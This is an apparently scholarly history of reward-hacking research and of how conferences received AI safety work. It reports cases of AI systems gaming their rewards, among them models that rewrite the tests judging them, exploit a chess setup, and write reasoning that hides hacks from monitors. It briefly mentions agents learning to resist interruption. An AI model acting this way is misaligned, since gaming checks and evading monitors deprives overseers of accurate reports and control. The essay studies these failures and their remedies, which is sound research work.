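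- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** it gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it shuts off its vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to tell rubbish from lost property, but can't ask the owner about every item.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out mopping techniques and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** it learned its habits in an office, and they are dangerous in a factory.

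Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes, and they named six. They were answering the obvious objection that each case is one designer's mistake, which that designer should fix.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent can't observe the goal fully | A robot that closes its eyes sees a clean office |
| Complicated systems have bugs | An agent finds a programming error that gives it a huge reward |
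| The reward depends on a learned concept | A neural network scores some strange input far too highly |
| A measure stops working once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law) | A robot rewarded for using bleach pours it down the drain |
| The measure feeds on itself | Popular adverts get larger type, which makes them more popular |
| The reward is computed somewhere in the world | An agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score |

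"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sketched ten remedies and called them preliminary. One was to cap the reward, so that an unlikely exploit can't yield enough reward to be worth seeking. Another was to combine several rewards, since an exploit that works on one may not work on the rest. Researchers could fit the reward in advance and freeze it, so that the agent can't influence it. They could leave deliberate loopholes, called trip wires, and stop any agent that uses one. They could also penalize an agent that plans ahead for planning to tamper with its reward, before the tampering takes effect.

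Most of this was new to its audience, but some of it had appeared in earlier machine-learning work. Amodei and colleagues wrote that less prior work existed on wrong objectives than on problems such as safe exploration. Their 170 references include Bostrom, Dewey, Armstrong and the CIRL paper, along with much econometrics and control theory. They don't include the 1999 shaping theorem, the circling bicycle or the work of Singh and colleagues, all of which had appeared at well-known conferences. Here researchers with a safety motive passed over machine-learning results on the problem they were describing, the reverse of machine-learning researchers ignoring safety ideas.

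In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited", Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe analysed real incidents and found that the 2016 paper's vocabulary covered only some of what goes wrong when organisations use AI. They called for a broader framing that includes the people and institutions around a system. The 2016 paper defines accidents as unintended, so if a taxi company knowingly lets its cars pass close to cyclists to save time, the harm to cyclists doesn't count as one. Amodei and colleagues listed fairness, privacy and misuse as related problems that deserved work, but left them outside the paper's scope. I think Raji and Dobbe are right about the framing, but the technical problem is still real, because a company with good intentions can still write a bad reward.

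### A boat, some gridworlds and a list

The best-known example came six months later, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

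The same problem had appeared in the bicycle example eighteen years earlier, but the post mentions neither that example nor the shaping theorem. The possible remedies it suggests are learning from demonstrations, asking people for feedback, and inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. It also notes that such rewards could have faults of their own.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) turned problems of this kind into tests that anyone could run. Each test is a grid of at most ten by ten squares. The agent trains on a visible reward, while a hidden performance score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In the boat race, the hidden score counts laps, but the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow square in the clockwise direction. It can therefore earn as much by stepping back and forth over one arrow as by going round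 the track. In another test, the agent earns points for tomato plants that look watered, and it can make every plant look watered by putting a bucket over its head.

Leike and colleagues trained two leading algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to move back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps, and to put on the bucket that made the tomatoes look watered. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that the tests might seem unfair, because the reward didn't favor laps, but they argued that real designers also leave things out and that agents should follow the spirit of a reward. They distinguished these tests from ones where the visible reward is correct, such as coping with a changed environment. Better learning improves an agent's performance when the reward is correct, but gives it no incentive to correct a faulty one. Their explanation of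 the boat race cites the 1999 reward-shaping theorem, so by 2017 safety researchers had made the connection that the earlier papers missed.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collected about 60 examples from existing lists and from other researchers. In one, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm turned the red block upside down instead. In another, a simulated hand that learned from human judgements hovered between the camera and the ball, so it appeared to have grasped the ball.

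The post also explains why many researchers weren't worried. Someone who uses a game to compare learning algorithms wants to know which one scores highest, so an agent that finds a loophole shows that its algorithm works well. The same behaviour is a failure only for someone who wants the intended task done, such as stacking the blocks. By 2022 the boat was a stock example, and a theory paper could open by calling such outcomes well known.

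### Measuring the damage

A list of failures can't show how often a flawed reward causes harm, because it leaves out the flawed rewards that worked. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately tested nine flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. For each flawed reward, they trained neural networks of very different sizes on it and scored them on the true reward. Steinhardt had also co-written "Concrete Problems".

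| Flaw | Meaning | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Right concerns, wrong balance | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong concept | A different measure replaces the goal, or a concern is missing | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | Measures only part of the area or time that matters | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases are too few to support firm conclusions about the types, but the pattern matches the street example, where the missing feature did more damage than the wrong weight.

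The paper's most striking result is that some failures appear suddenly as networks get larger. In one task, a controlled car has to merge onto a busy motorway. The true goal is short journeys, but the flawed reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merge the car, which slows the others slightly. Above a certain size, networks stop the car on the slip road and leave it there. If 20 cars do 100 km/h while the controlled car does 0, the average is about 95 km/h. If merging slows all 21 cars to 90 km/h, the average is lower, so the reward favours keeping the car stopped.

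In the pandemic task, the flawed reward left out political cost, and larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see any sign of infection. In the Atari game, larger networks did no harm under a reward that penalised jerky movement too little, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In most of the nine cases the flawed and true rewards were strongly correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation beforehand would have seen no warning. Pan and colleagues also released a test for programs that try to detect a faulty policy by comparing it with a trusted one.

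Joar Skalse and colleagues asked whether any imperfect reward could be safe to optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, from the same year, they compare a true reward R with a proxy R′, which is the reward the agent gets in its place. Write J(π) for the expected total of R under policy π, and J′(π) for that of R′. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π₁ and π₂ with

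J′(π₁) < J′(π₂) but J(π₁) > J(π₂).

Switching from π₁ to π₂ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no two policies are related this way, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

In the street example, the person's rewards for waiting, passing wide and squeezing past were 2, 1 and −6. A proxy that gives 1 point for either of the first two and 0 for squeezing past misses the difference between waiting and passing wide but never reverses the person's ranking, so it is unhackable on these three policies. It becomes hackable if the car can choose at random. If the car waits 95% of the time and squeezes past 5% of the time, the person's reward is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 6 = 1.6, compared with 1 for always passing wide. The proxy gives this mixture 0.95 and always passing wide 1, so it ranks the worse policy higher.

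The main theorem generalises this result. If all randomised policies are allowed, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. When two non-constant rewards rank policies differently, their sums increase in different directions, so some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the set of policies is finite, however, useful unhackable proxies always exist, as in the example before randomising.

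The definition is strict because it doesn't distinguish a disaster from a tiny reversal between two policies that no training would ever find. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee but doesn't predict how much harm a given proxy will do.

Engineers were making such errors in rewards meant for real vehicles. Bradley Knox, who had co-invented TAMER, worked with Peter Stone and researchers at Bosch on "Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" (2021). They applied eight simple checks to rewards from published papers on self-driving cars and found flaws nearly everywhere. One check calculates how often a car could crash before it would score higher by staying parked. If a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and takes off 100 for a crash, a car that crashes every 150 kilometres still scores higher than a parked one. Even the strictest reward they could analyse this way allowed far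 more crashes than their estimate for drunk teenage drivers. Most of the surveyed researchers presumably just wanted a car that learned to drive in a simulator, and a rough reward may be good enough for that.

### Optimising a reward model too far

Learned rewards have the same problem. OpenAI's summarisation papers had already reported that too much training against a reward model made summaries worse, and in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the size of this effect. Schulman was another co-author of "Concrete Problems".

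Having people judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the team replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. They used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how good its answers really were.

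They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The other, best-of-n, writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To compare them, the team measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which averages the same log ratio that RLHF uses as a penalty. With d for the square root of the KL, the gold score followed

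best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how fast the answers improve at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors counteract that improvement. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from more keeps raising the proxy score while the answers get worse, and at d = 4 they are no better than at the start.

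Larger proxies and more training data moved the peak in gold score further out. The KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance in these experiments, so it worked much like stopping early. The gold model is also a network trained on human judgements, and a person might object to faults that it shares with the proxies. The curves therefore show how the proxies' errors grow relative to the gold model, and real users could well notice problems before or after the gold score starts to fall.

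Showing reward hacking as a curve with a peak gave engineers something they could look for in their own training runs. This was much easier to use than a warning that a cleaning robot might waste bleach.

### Coding and reasoning models

The curves also helped persuade some developers not to use learned rewards. DeepSeek wrote in its January 2025 report on R1 that it had not used a neural reward model to train R1-Zero to reason, partly because such a model may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. It used a program to check the answers instead.

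Programs that check a model's work can also have loopholes. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) points out that when a reward comes from running code, the model interacts with the computer that calculates it, which ordinary RLHF doesn't allow. In its experiments, models could rewrite the tests that judged them, and they learned to do so during training without being prompted. Amodei and colleagues had described this problem in 2016 as one that arises because the reward is computed somewhere in the world.

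*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3's base model by reinforcement learning, on identical tasks with tools. R1-Zero hacked substantially more often. The paper also gathers reports from outside evaluators. Palisade Research found reasoning models, including R1, exploiting the set-up when told to win at chess, and METR found reward hacking in OpenAI's o3. In METR's 2025 figures, the rate varied widely by task. METR counted hacks in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could often see the scoring code, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on a broader set of software tasks.

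Reward-hacking rates from different papers are hard to compare because the papers count different things. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) counts an answer as a hack if the solution is wrong and the model writes its own test function that always passes. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) labels individual passages, and counts those where the model commits to a hack but not those where it only considers one.

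*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that four open models trained on coding tasks all learned to hack. Prohibitions in the prompt delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. Hacking also appeared when the models had only read documents about the test system in earlier training and their prompts didn't mention the subject. The models' written reasoning often didn't honestly describe what their code did, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning can miss hacks. OpenAI researchers had reported in 2025 that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught many hacks, but that training the model to satisfy the monitor could make the reasoning less informative without ending the hacking.

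*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares several countermeasures to reward hacking on small models. The simplest subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward whenever a checker detects a hack. As this penalty increased, one model's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on one public set of coding problems and from 14% to 3% on another. Another method removes hacked solutions from the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning starts, and hacking then stayed near zero throughout training. Every method tested brought hacking below 20%, but only these two kept the model's honest performance up. Inoculation prompting, a popular method that tells a model during training that hacking is acceptable there in the hope that it won't hack elsewhere, did worse on honest performance.

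*From Rebound to Remedy* uses pairs of contrasting sentences to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that is associated with taking shortcuts. When an attempt at a coding task shows this pattern, training gives the model less credit for it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* reports a training method that suppressed reward hacking under several different prompts and kept the gains in accuracy, without redesigning the reward or detecting exploits.

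*IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer the reward that a trained language model seems to be following, and splits that reward into a clean part and a part that reflects hacking. Developers can then retrain the model on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part as a penalty, or cap the hacking part and raise the penalty automatically whenever the model exceeds the cap. Chatbot developers had mostly ignored IRL, and this is one of the few cases where it returned to language-model training as a repair tool.

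### Credit for the term and use of the remedies

Papers differ in whether they cite a source for reward hacking, and which one. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* credits Amodei and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues when it defines the term. *From Rebound to Remedy* introduces it as "a persistent failure mode" without a source. DeepSeek's R1 report uses the term without a citation when it explains why it avoided neural reward models, then cites Gao and colleagues when it says that models which score each step of reasoning lead to hacking. A citation index would therefore link R1 to that 2022 measurement paper from OpenAI but not to "Concrete Problems", the 2016 paper that made the problem a research topic, though the two papers share an author. Some writers still name the source, so uncredited use of the term is at an early stage.

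The remedies from 2016 fared less well. A few have recognisable counterparts, although a resemblance doesn't prove influence.

| Remedy proposed in 2016 | Closest later practice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the reward in advance and freeze it | Reward models in standard RLHF | Became routine, but models learned to exploit the frozen reward |
| Combine several rewards | The average of three networks in the 2017 preference experiments | Later RLHF papers mostly used one network |
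| Leave loopholes and watch them | Coding tasks with known exploits | Used in research to measure hacking |
| Penalise changes to the environment | Methods for avoiding side effects | Developed mainly by safety researchers |

The last row concerns side effects, which "Concrete Problems" treated separately from reward hacking. Researchers developed a series of methods for avoiding them, including those in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). Both papers cite much of the same small literature, including the gridworlds and the specification-gaming post, and one thanks Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah for comments. The 2026 work on coding models instead uses detectors, penalties and filtered data.

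The idea of reward hacking spread much further than the remedies proposed with it in 2016. I suspect this is mainly because reward hacking turns up in people's own training runs and spoils their products, so they need a name for it whatever they think about advanced AI. The remedies were a paragraph each, and most needed years of work before anyone could try them on a large model, whereas developers can add a penalty for detected hacks in an afternoon.

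But the quick methods depend on recognising a hack. *Countdown-Code* notes that all the interventions it compares need some access during training to the true reward or to whether the model hacked, and that they are meant to avoid the resource-intensive step of checking every answer exactly. Amodei and colleagues had listed the resources needed for such checking as a separate problem, which they called scalable oversight.

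## How conferences received the work: reviews, workshops and acceptance counts

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where a few anonymous reviewers read each submission and recommend whether to accept it. NIPS accepted three central papers on reward learning in 2016 and 2017 and published their reviews. Most of the ten reviewers judged the papers as ordinary machine learning and didn't discuss the authors' worries about badly stated goals. In those years, people debated such worries mostly at workshops. By 2026, about a twelfth of the papers accepted at the main machine-learning conferences were on safety, and most of those came from researchers with no known link to a safety organisation.

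### What the NIPS reviewers wrote

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented CIRL as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, but none of the four reviewers mentioned value alignment. One described the paper as a model for learning from demonstration, and the others wrote about IRL or about cooperation between humans and robots. All four said they had read the whole paper and understood it reasonably well, so they probably hadn't overlooked its motive. One did ask for more on King Midas, because some readers might not know the story. Midas's wish that everything he touched would turn to gold is a stock example of a badly stated goal.

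The reviewers mostly wanted evidence that the game was useful. One asked for results on real data. Another thought the paper's value depended on how realistic the model was, and complained that the first example came on page 6. A third liked the general framework but found the theory straightforward, and wondered whether teaching had beaten expert demonstration in the grid test only because the robot saw a single demonstration. The last reviewer doubted the work's quality and novelty, and thought the proof that turns the game into a one-player problem was either wrong or unclear. Later researchers built on that result, so the proof was probably unclear rather than wrong.

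The three reviewers of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* disagreed about how new a paper needs to be. One called the method "a trivially extension" of earlier ones. Another hesitated to accept the paper because the method differed little from existing preference-based reinforcement learning apart from the neural network and the harder tasks. The third noted that it had little theory and no guarantees, but urged acceptance and expected it to "get a lot of attention from the community". None of them mentioned safety, although the paper cites Bostrom and "Concrete Problems". The two critics were right that the method closely resembled earlier work, as the team had acknowledged, but scaling it up is what later made it useful for language models.

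Two of these reviewers also noted the odd result that, in some tasks, an agent trained on comparisons did better than one trained on the true reward. One found this hard to accept because some comparisons came from a program that checked which clip had earned more true reward, and these should contain less information than the reward itself. The reviewer who favoured acceptance suggested that people judge how promising a situation looks as well as the reward earned so far, in which case their answers would work like the hints in reward shaping. This explanation fits the driving game, where contractors preferred clips in which the agent was catching up with the car ahead, but it can't explain the program's answers, which depended only on reward already earned.

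Reviewers were warmer about Inverse Reward Design, also by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. One wrote that it offered "useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem" and recommended acceptance, but wanted a real task with a reward from a human. Another found the topic highly relevant to NIPS but suspected serious confusion at the core of the method. The probabilities in the paper's model of the designer have to add up to 1 over all the rewards the designer might have written, but the reviewer thought they should add up to 1 over the possible true rewards. A reply from the authors cleared this up, and the reviewer changed the score. The third reviewer wanted a clear definition of reward hacking and a better illustration of it, such as a race track on which the agent cuts corners or drives over people.

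NIPS selected the paper for an oral presentation, which only a small share of accepted papers receive. The selection may reflect how the paper was written more than any change in the field's attitude. In the abstract, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues promise a step towards preventing reward hacking and negative side effects, two of the problems that "Concrete Problems" had named the year before. Reviewers could hardly discuss the paper without discussing badly stated rewards, whereas they could easily assess CIRL as game theory.

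The reviewers' opinions predicted later uptake poorly. The paper that two of them found unoriginal became the basis for training chatbots, while Inverse Reward Design led to much less follow-up work.

Later reviewers also tolerated thin experiments when they found a problem new. In 2019, NeurIPS reviewers thought Tschiatschek and colleagues' results were weak because their method for teaching learners with their own preferences didn't scale and assumed a linear reward. But the reviewers decided the problem's novelty outweighed these weaknesses. Reviewers of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats many kinds of human feedback as choices, at first wondered whether it was more of a literature review, but changed their minds after the authors replied. A reviewer of *AvE* (2020), a paper on helping people without inferring their goals, counted its user study among its strengths.

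### A rejection that changed a paper

NIPS published reviews only for papers it accepted, so those reviews can't show how often reviewers turned down similar work or why. ICLR also posts reviews of rejected submissions on OpenReview, and comparing accepted and rejected papers there would be better evidence. One author has also described a rejection in detail.

Lawrence Chan was an undergraduate intern at Russell's Berkeley centre in 2017 when Hadfield-Menell suggested a variant of CIRL in which the human doesn't know the reward either and has to learn it by trial and error. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* (2026), Chan recalls calling it "cooperative reinforcement learning" and rushing it to ICML. The reviewers objected that the framework was general but most of the experiments covered only multi-armed bandits, problems where someone repeatedly chooses between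 options with unknown payoffs. They asked what the practical lessons were and whether any theorems supported them. Many also misunderstood which player the learning algorithm controlled.

ICML rejected the paper, an offshoot of CIRL, in April 2018. The team narrowed it to bandits, added theory and renamed it *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. They missed the ICLR deadline, so they submitted it to HRI, a smaller conference on human-robot interaction that the team's two professors liked. HRI accepted it for 2019. The venue is therefore weak evidence of a connection with robotics, and so is the word "robot". Chan remembers that researchers used the word partly because some of them were roboticists and partly because some academics still disliked the term "AI".

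The published version doesn't mention CIRL. In *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan calls the omission a serious problem, since CIRL was the real inspiration, and "an overreaction to the reviewers". The two posts disagree on whether those reviewers worked for ICML or ICLR. Someone who read only the bibliography would conclude that the paper was independent of CIRL, although CIRL's lead author had proposed the project and co-written the paper.

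### From ethics workshops to machine-learning workshops

Safety writers found it easier to get into workshops, which are short meetings attached to a conference, usually with lighter reviewing. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced that an ethics workshop at AAAI, the main American AI conference, had accepted a paper called "Corrigibility". AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* lists it among the 14 papers from the 2015 workshop. The list also includes Armstrong's paper on agents that expect their values to change, and "Concept Learning for Safe Autonomous AI", whose title suggests a topic close to feature mismatch. Other papers covered the future of work, teaching ethics with science fiction, and whether a machine may lie to persuade someone.

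The 2016 AAAI workshop *AI, Ethics, and Society* had 11 papers, including one on defining human values for value learners, one on teaching values through stories, and one proposing "quantilizers". These are agents that limit the damage from a faulty reward by choosing at random among the better actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. A researcher in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would have had little reason to look for technical ideas like these at an ethics workshop.

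The ethics workshop that accepted Soares's paper on value learning was at IJCAI, another general AI conference. An AAAI symposium had already accepted the paper, according to MIRI's *May 2016 Newsletter* (2016). In the same newsletter, MIRI announced a machine-learning research programme that would occupy half its team. The AAAI series continued with the *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017), which had talks on teaching ethics to AI practitioners and on social attitudes to AI rebellion.

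A few papers on long-term safety got into main conferences. In 2016 UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, accepted "Safely Interruptible Agents", which proved that some standard learning algorithms don't learn to resist interruption and others need only a small change to avoid it. *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016) lists six papers from that year's NIPS that were relevant to long-term safety. CIRL and a paper on safe exploration were in the main conference, and the other four were in workshops. Most of the six were related to IRL, and Krakovna hoped for more variety the next year.

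Three of the four workshop papers came from Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop that had also met at ICML in June. One was "Should Robots Have Off Switches?", probably an early form of the Berkeley paper on obedient robots. Two of the six organisers of the June meeting worked at MIRI, according to ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), but the workshop description there is about self-driving cars and dependable systems. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which helped sponsor the 29-paper NIPS meeting, was more open about the purpose. CSER explains in *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* (2016) that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers somewhere to publish.

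The announcements soon became more explicit about rewards. The table draws on the call for papers for the first meeting (Steinhardt 2016, *CfP*) and on the official pages for the later ones, which were *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* at NeurIPS and at ICML, and *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* at NeurIPS.

| Workshop | What the announcement covers that bears on goals |
|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning, ICML 2016 | How an agent should act when unsure of its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces |
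| Reliable Machine Learning, NIPS 2016 | Human-robot interaction, wrong models, and adapting to new objectives |
| Reliable Machine Learning, ICML 2017 | Human-robot interaction, game theory and cognitive science |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS 2017 | Value alignment, with learning rewards that reflect human preferences as the first challenge |

Three of the five organisers of the last workshop had also run the NIPS meeting a year earlier. They now wrote openly about agents that "hack" their rewards, and Jan Leike gave a talk called *Learning Reward Functions* (2017). Much the same people had moved from discussing reliability to discussing value alignment in under two years. Several of them had been working on value alignment all along, so they had probably become more confident that machine-learning researchers would accept the topic.

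Other workshop organisers tried to bring safety researchers together with people who worked on present-day failures. The organisers of the SafeAI 2019 workshop at AAAI, for example, wanted to connect short-term with long-term issues. CSER's *SafeAI 2019* (2019) lists talks on adversarial robustness and on checking neural networks mathematically, and papers on robot motion planning and the negative side effects of plans.

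The web page for ICLR's 2019 workshop *Safe Machine Learning* lists reward hacking first among its topics, but most of the submissions were about other subjects. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) counts 35 accepted papers, including 14 on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a model) and 5 on long-term safety or value alignment. About a hundred people attended.

One of the five papers, by Ryan Carey, tested quantilizers on three familiar tasks in which the reward the agent saw differed from the true one. The quantilizers earned more true reward than ordinary reinforcement learning or imitation. Another, by David Krueger and colleagues, gives the example of a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and could make this easier by waking the owner early. At the panels, participants compared reward hacking to an adversarial example,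 since the agent finds behaviour that its reward function scores too highly. They also warned that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough to help with value alignment.

By 2019 the subject had also reached the main programme at ICML, where the tutorial *Safe Machine Learning* covered objectives that only stand in for what people want.

### Robotics conferences and newer outlets

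Roboticists could publish on reward learning at their regular conferences, without special workshops. The Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) accepted the 2018 Berkeley paper on missing features, HRI accepted the one on feature traces, and Robotics: Science and Systems accepted Sadigh's first paper on choosing preference questions. At these conferences, researchers could present uncertainty about a reward as an engineering matter. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a CoRL paper, starts from the fact that designers keep revising a reward as they discover failures. The robot treats the current reward as uncertain, looks for situations where it may go wrong, and shows them to the designer during development. In a driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. The method builds on the same idea as Inverse Reward Design.

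Once chatbots depended on human preferences, mainstream researchers began to hold workshops devoted to preference learning, including "The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning" at ICML in 2023. Reinforcement-learning researchers started their own conference, the Reinforcement Learning Conference, in 2024. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) began holding meetings on both safety and ethics in 2025.

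AAAI, where safety papers once shared a workshop with science-fiction teaching, announced a special track on AI alignment for its January 2026 conference (AAAI, 2025). The list of topics began with value alignment and reward modelling and also included superintelligence. Hadfield-Menell was one of the three chairs. Reviewers had to consider whether a paper dealt with a central problem in alignment and engaged with earlier alignment research, so they couldn't pass over the safety motive as CIRL's reviewers had. But authors had to choose between this track and the main one, and AAAI didn't allow transfers, so the main track's reviewers never assessed reward-learning papers submitted to the alignment track.

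Safety researchers have also set up outlets that don't depend on the large conferences. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, runs a series of meetings that included the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026). In September 2026 the editors of *The Alignment Journal* began inviting selected authors to submit, and they planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Hadfield-Menell is a senior editor and Paul Christiano is on the advisory board.

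In *An alignment journal*, the founders of a new alignment journal argue that machine-learning conferences overvalue short-term capability gains and rush their reviewers, while workshops filter papers poorly and don't count as formal publication. They also argue that only the most popular forum posts get deep criticism. They plan to pay reviewers, most likely $500 to $2,000 per paper, and to publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses.

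Their editorial rules favour theory. The editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model or dataset disappeared, and they decline "unprincipled training techniques evaluated primarily by performance". Under these rules, they might well have turned down Christiano's own 2017 paper, which had strong experiments but little theory. For now, they are also unlikely to review research on human-AI interaction, which would exclude much of roboticists' work on reward learning.

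### Counting accepted papers

The broadest count of papers at the main machine-learning conferences was published in 2026 and covers all 55,794 that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into AI safety and neighbouring classes such as fairness, truthfulness and general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

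| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share rose 25-fold, but the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers, so one misclassified paper would change it by a ninth. The largest relative jump came between 2023 and 2024, the first year in which all three conferences had submission deadlines after the release of ChatGPT. This timing suggests that language models contributed more to the growth than the arguments of 2015 did.

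The count gives little information about reward learning. The largest subjects within safety are interpretability, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Alignment training probably includes a good deal of work on RLHF, but the model may have used the general capabilities class for papers that improve a reward model just to make a chatbot more helpful. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, and the count's compilers acknowledge that the boundaries between classes are fuzzy. They also left out workshops, preprints and rejected papers, and none of the three conferences specialises in robotics. The figures therefore measure how much work authors present as safety research, and omit work that uses the ideas for other purposes.

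The makers then searched the papers for links to listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers they could retrieve (16%) had one. The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew from four to about 800. The true number of links is higher, because the search looked only for listed organisations, and only on the first page and at the beginning of the acknowledgements.

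Safety research has spread well beyond the organisations that started it. But much of the growth is in subjects such as interpretability and attempts to make chatbots misbehave, which many researchers would study even if they had never read about value learning.

### Who writes papers together

Researchers can share a conference without working together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined collaboration in 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled papers and authors by keywords and linked people who had written a paper together. About 83% of the links joined people from the same field. Five or fewer links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

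Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the two sides depends on very few people, because the best-connected 5% of authors account for 88.1% of the shortest paths between the sides. But with shuffled labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with a great many others, and not from anything specific to safety or ethics. About half of the authors had also used keywords from both sides, so the division is less sharp than it appears from the 83% figure. Roytburg and Miller welcome IASEAI as a place for the two sides to meet, but point out that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks.

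Their study measures the distance between safety and ethics, not between safety and robotics or IRL. None of the 12 conferences is a robotics conference. The safety keywords include "reward hacking" and "corrigibility", so an IRL paper that used either term could count as safety research, while one that described the same problem in other words could be left out entirely.

A similar map of safety and robotics would probably link the two fields through even fewer people. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote both the CIRL paper and the robot-arm papers, also helped organise the Aligned Artificial Intelligence workshop. Without her and her Berkeley collaborators, the map might show hardly any links.

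## What helped and what blocked uptake

Chatbot developers almost universally adopted the 2017 method for learning rewards from comparisons, but few used CIRL. NIPS accepted the papers on both ideas, a year apart. Both papers stated a safety motive, used standard mathematics and had authors whom machine-learning researchers already knew. These shared features can't explain the difference in uptake.

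### Researchers who worked in two fields

Most of the traceable transfers involved someone who worked in both AI safety and mainstream machine learning. Russell had founded IRL before he wrote about AI risk, and he changed what his students worked on. Hadfield-Menell recalled in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), that he started out in robotics and made value alignment his main subject about a year after his adviser began talking about it. Dragan took the problem of missing features from a safety paper and applied it to robot arms. Christiano, who trained as a theoretical computer scientist, co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and then led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons.

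Deep-learning researchers mostly ignored CIRL, even though its co-authors Russell, Dragan and Abbeel were exceptionally well connected in robotics and machine learning. Personal links probably look more important in the record than they were, because joint authorship is the easiest kind of influence to see. Someone who was influenced by a safety paper but never met its authors leaves much less of a trace. Personal links seem to matter most for getting an idea into a field in the first place. By 2023, the Stanford team that simplified training on preferences could learn everything it needed from published papers.

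### A transfer that took six months

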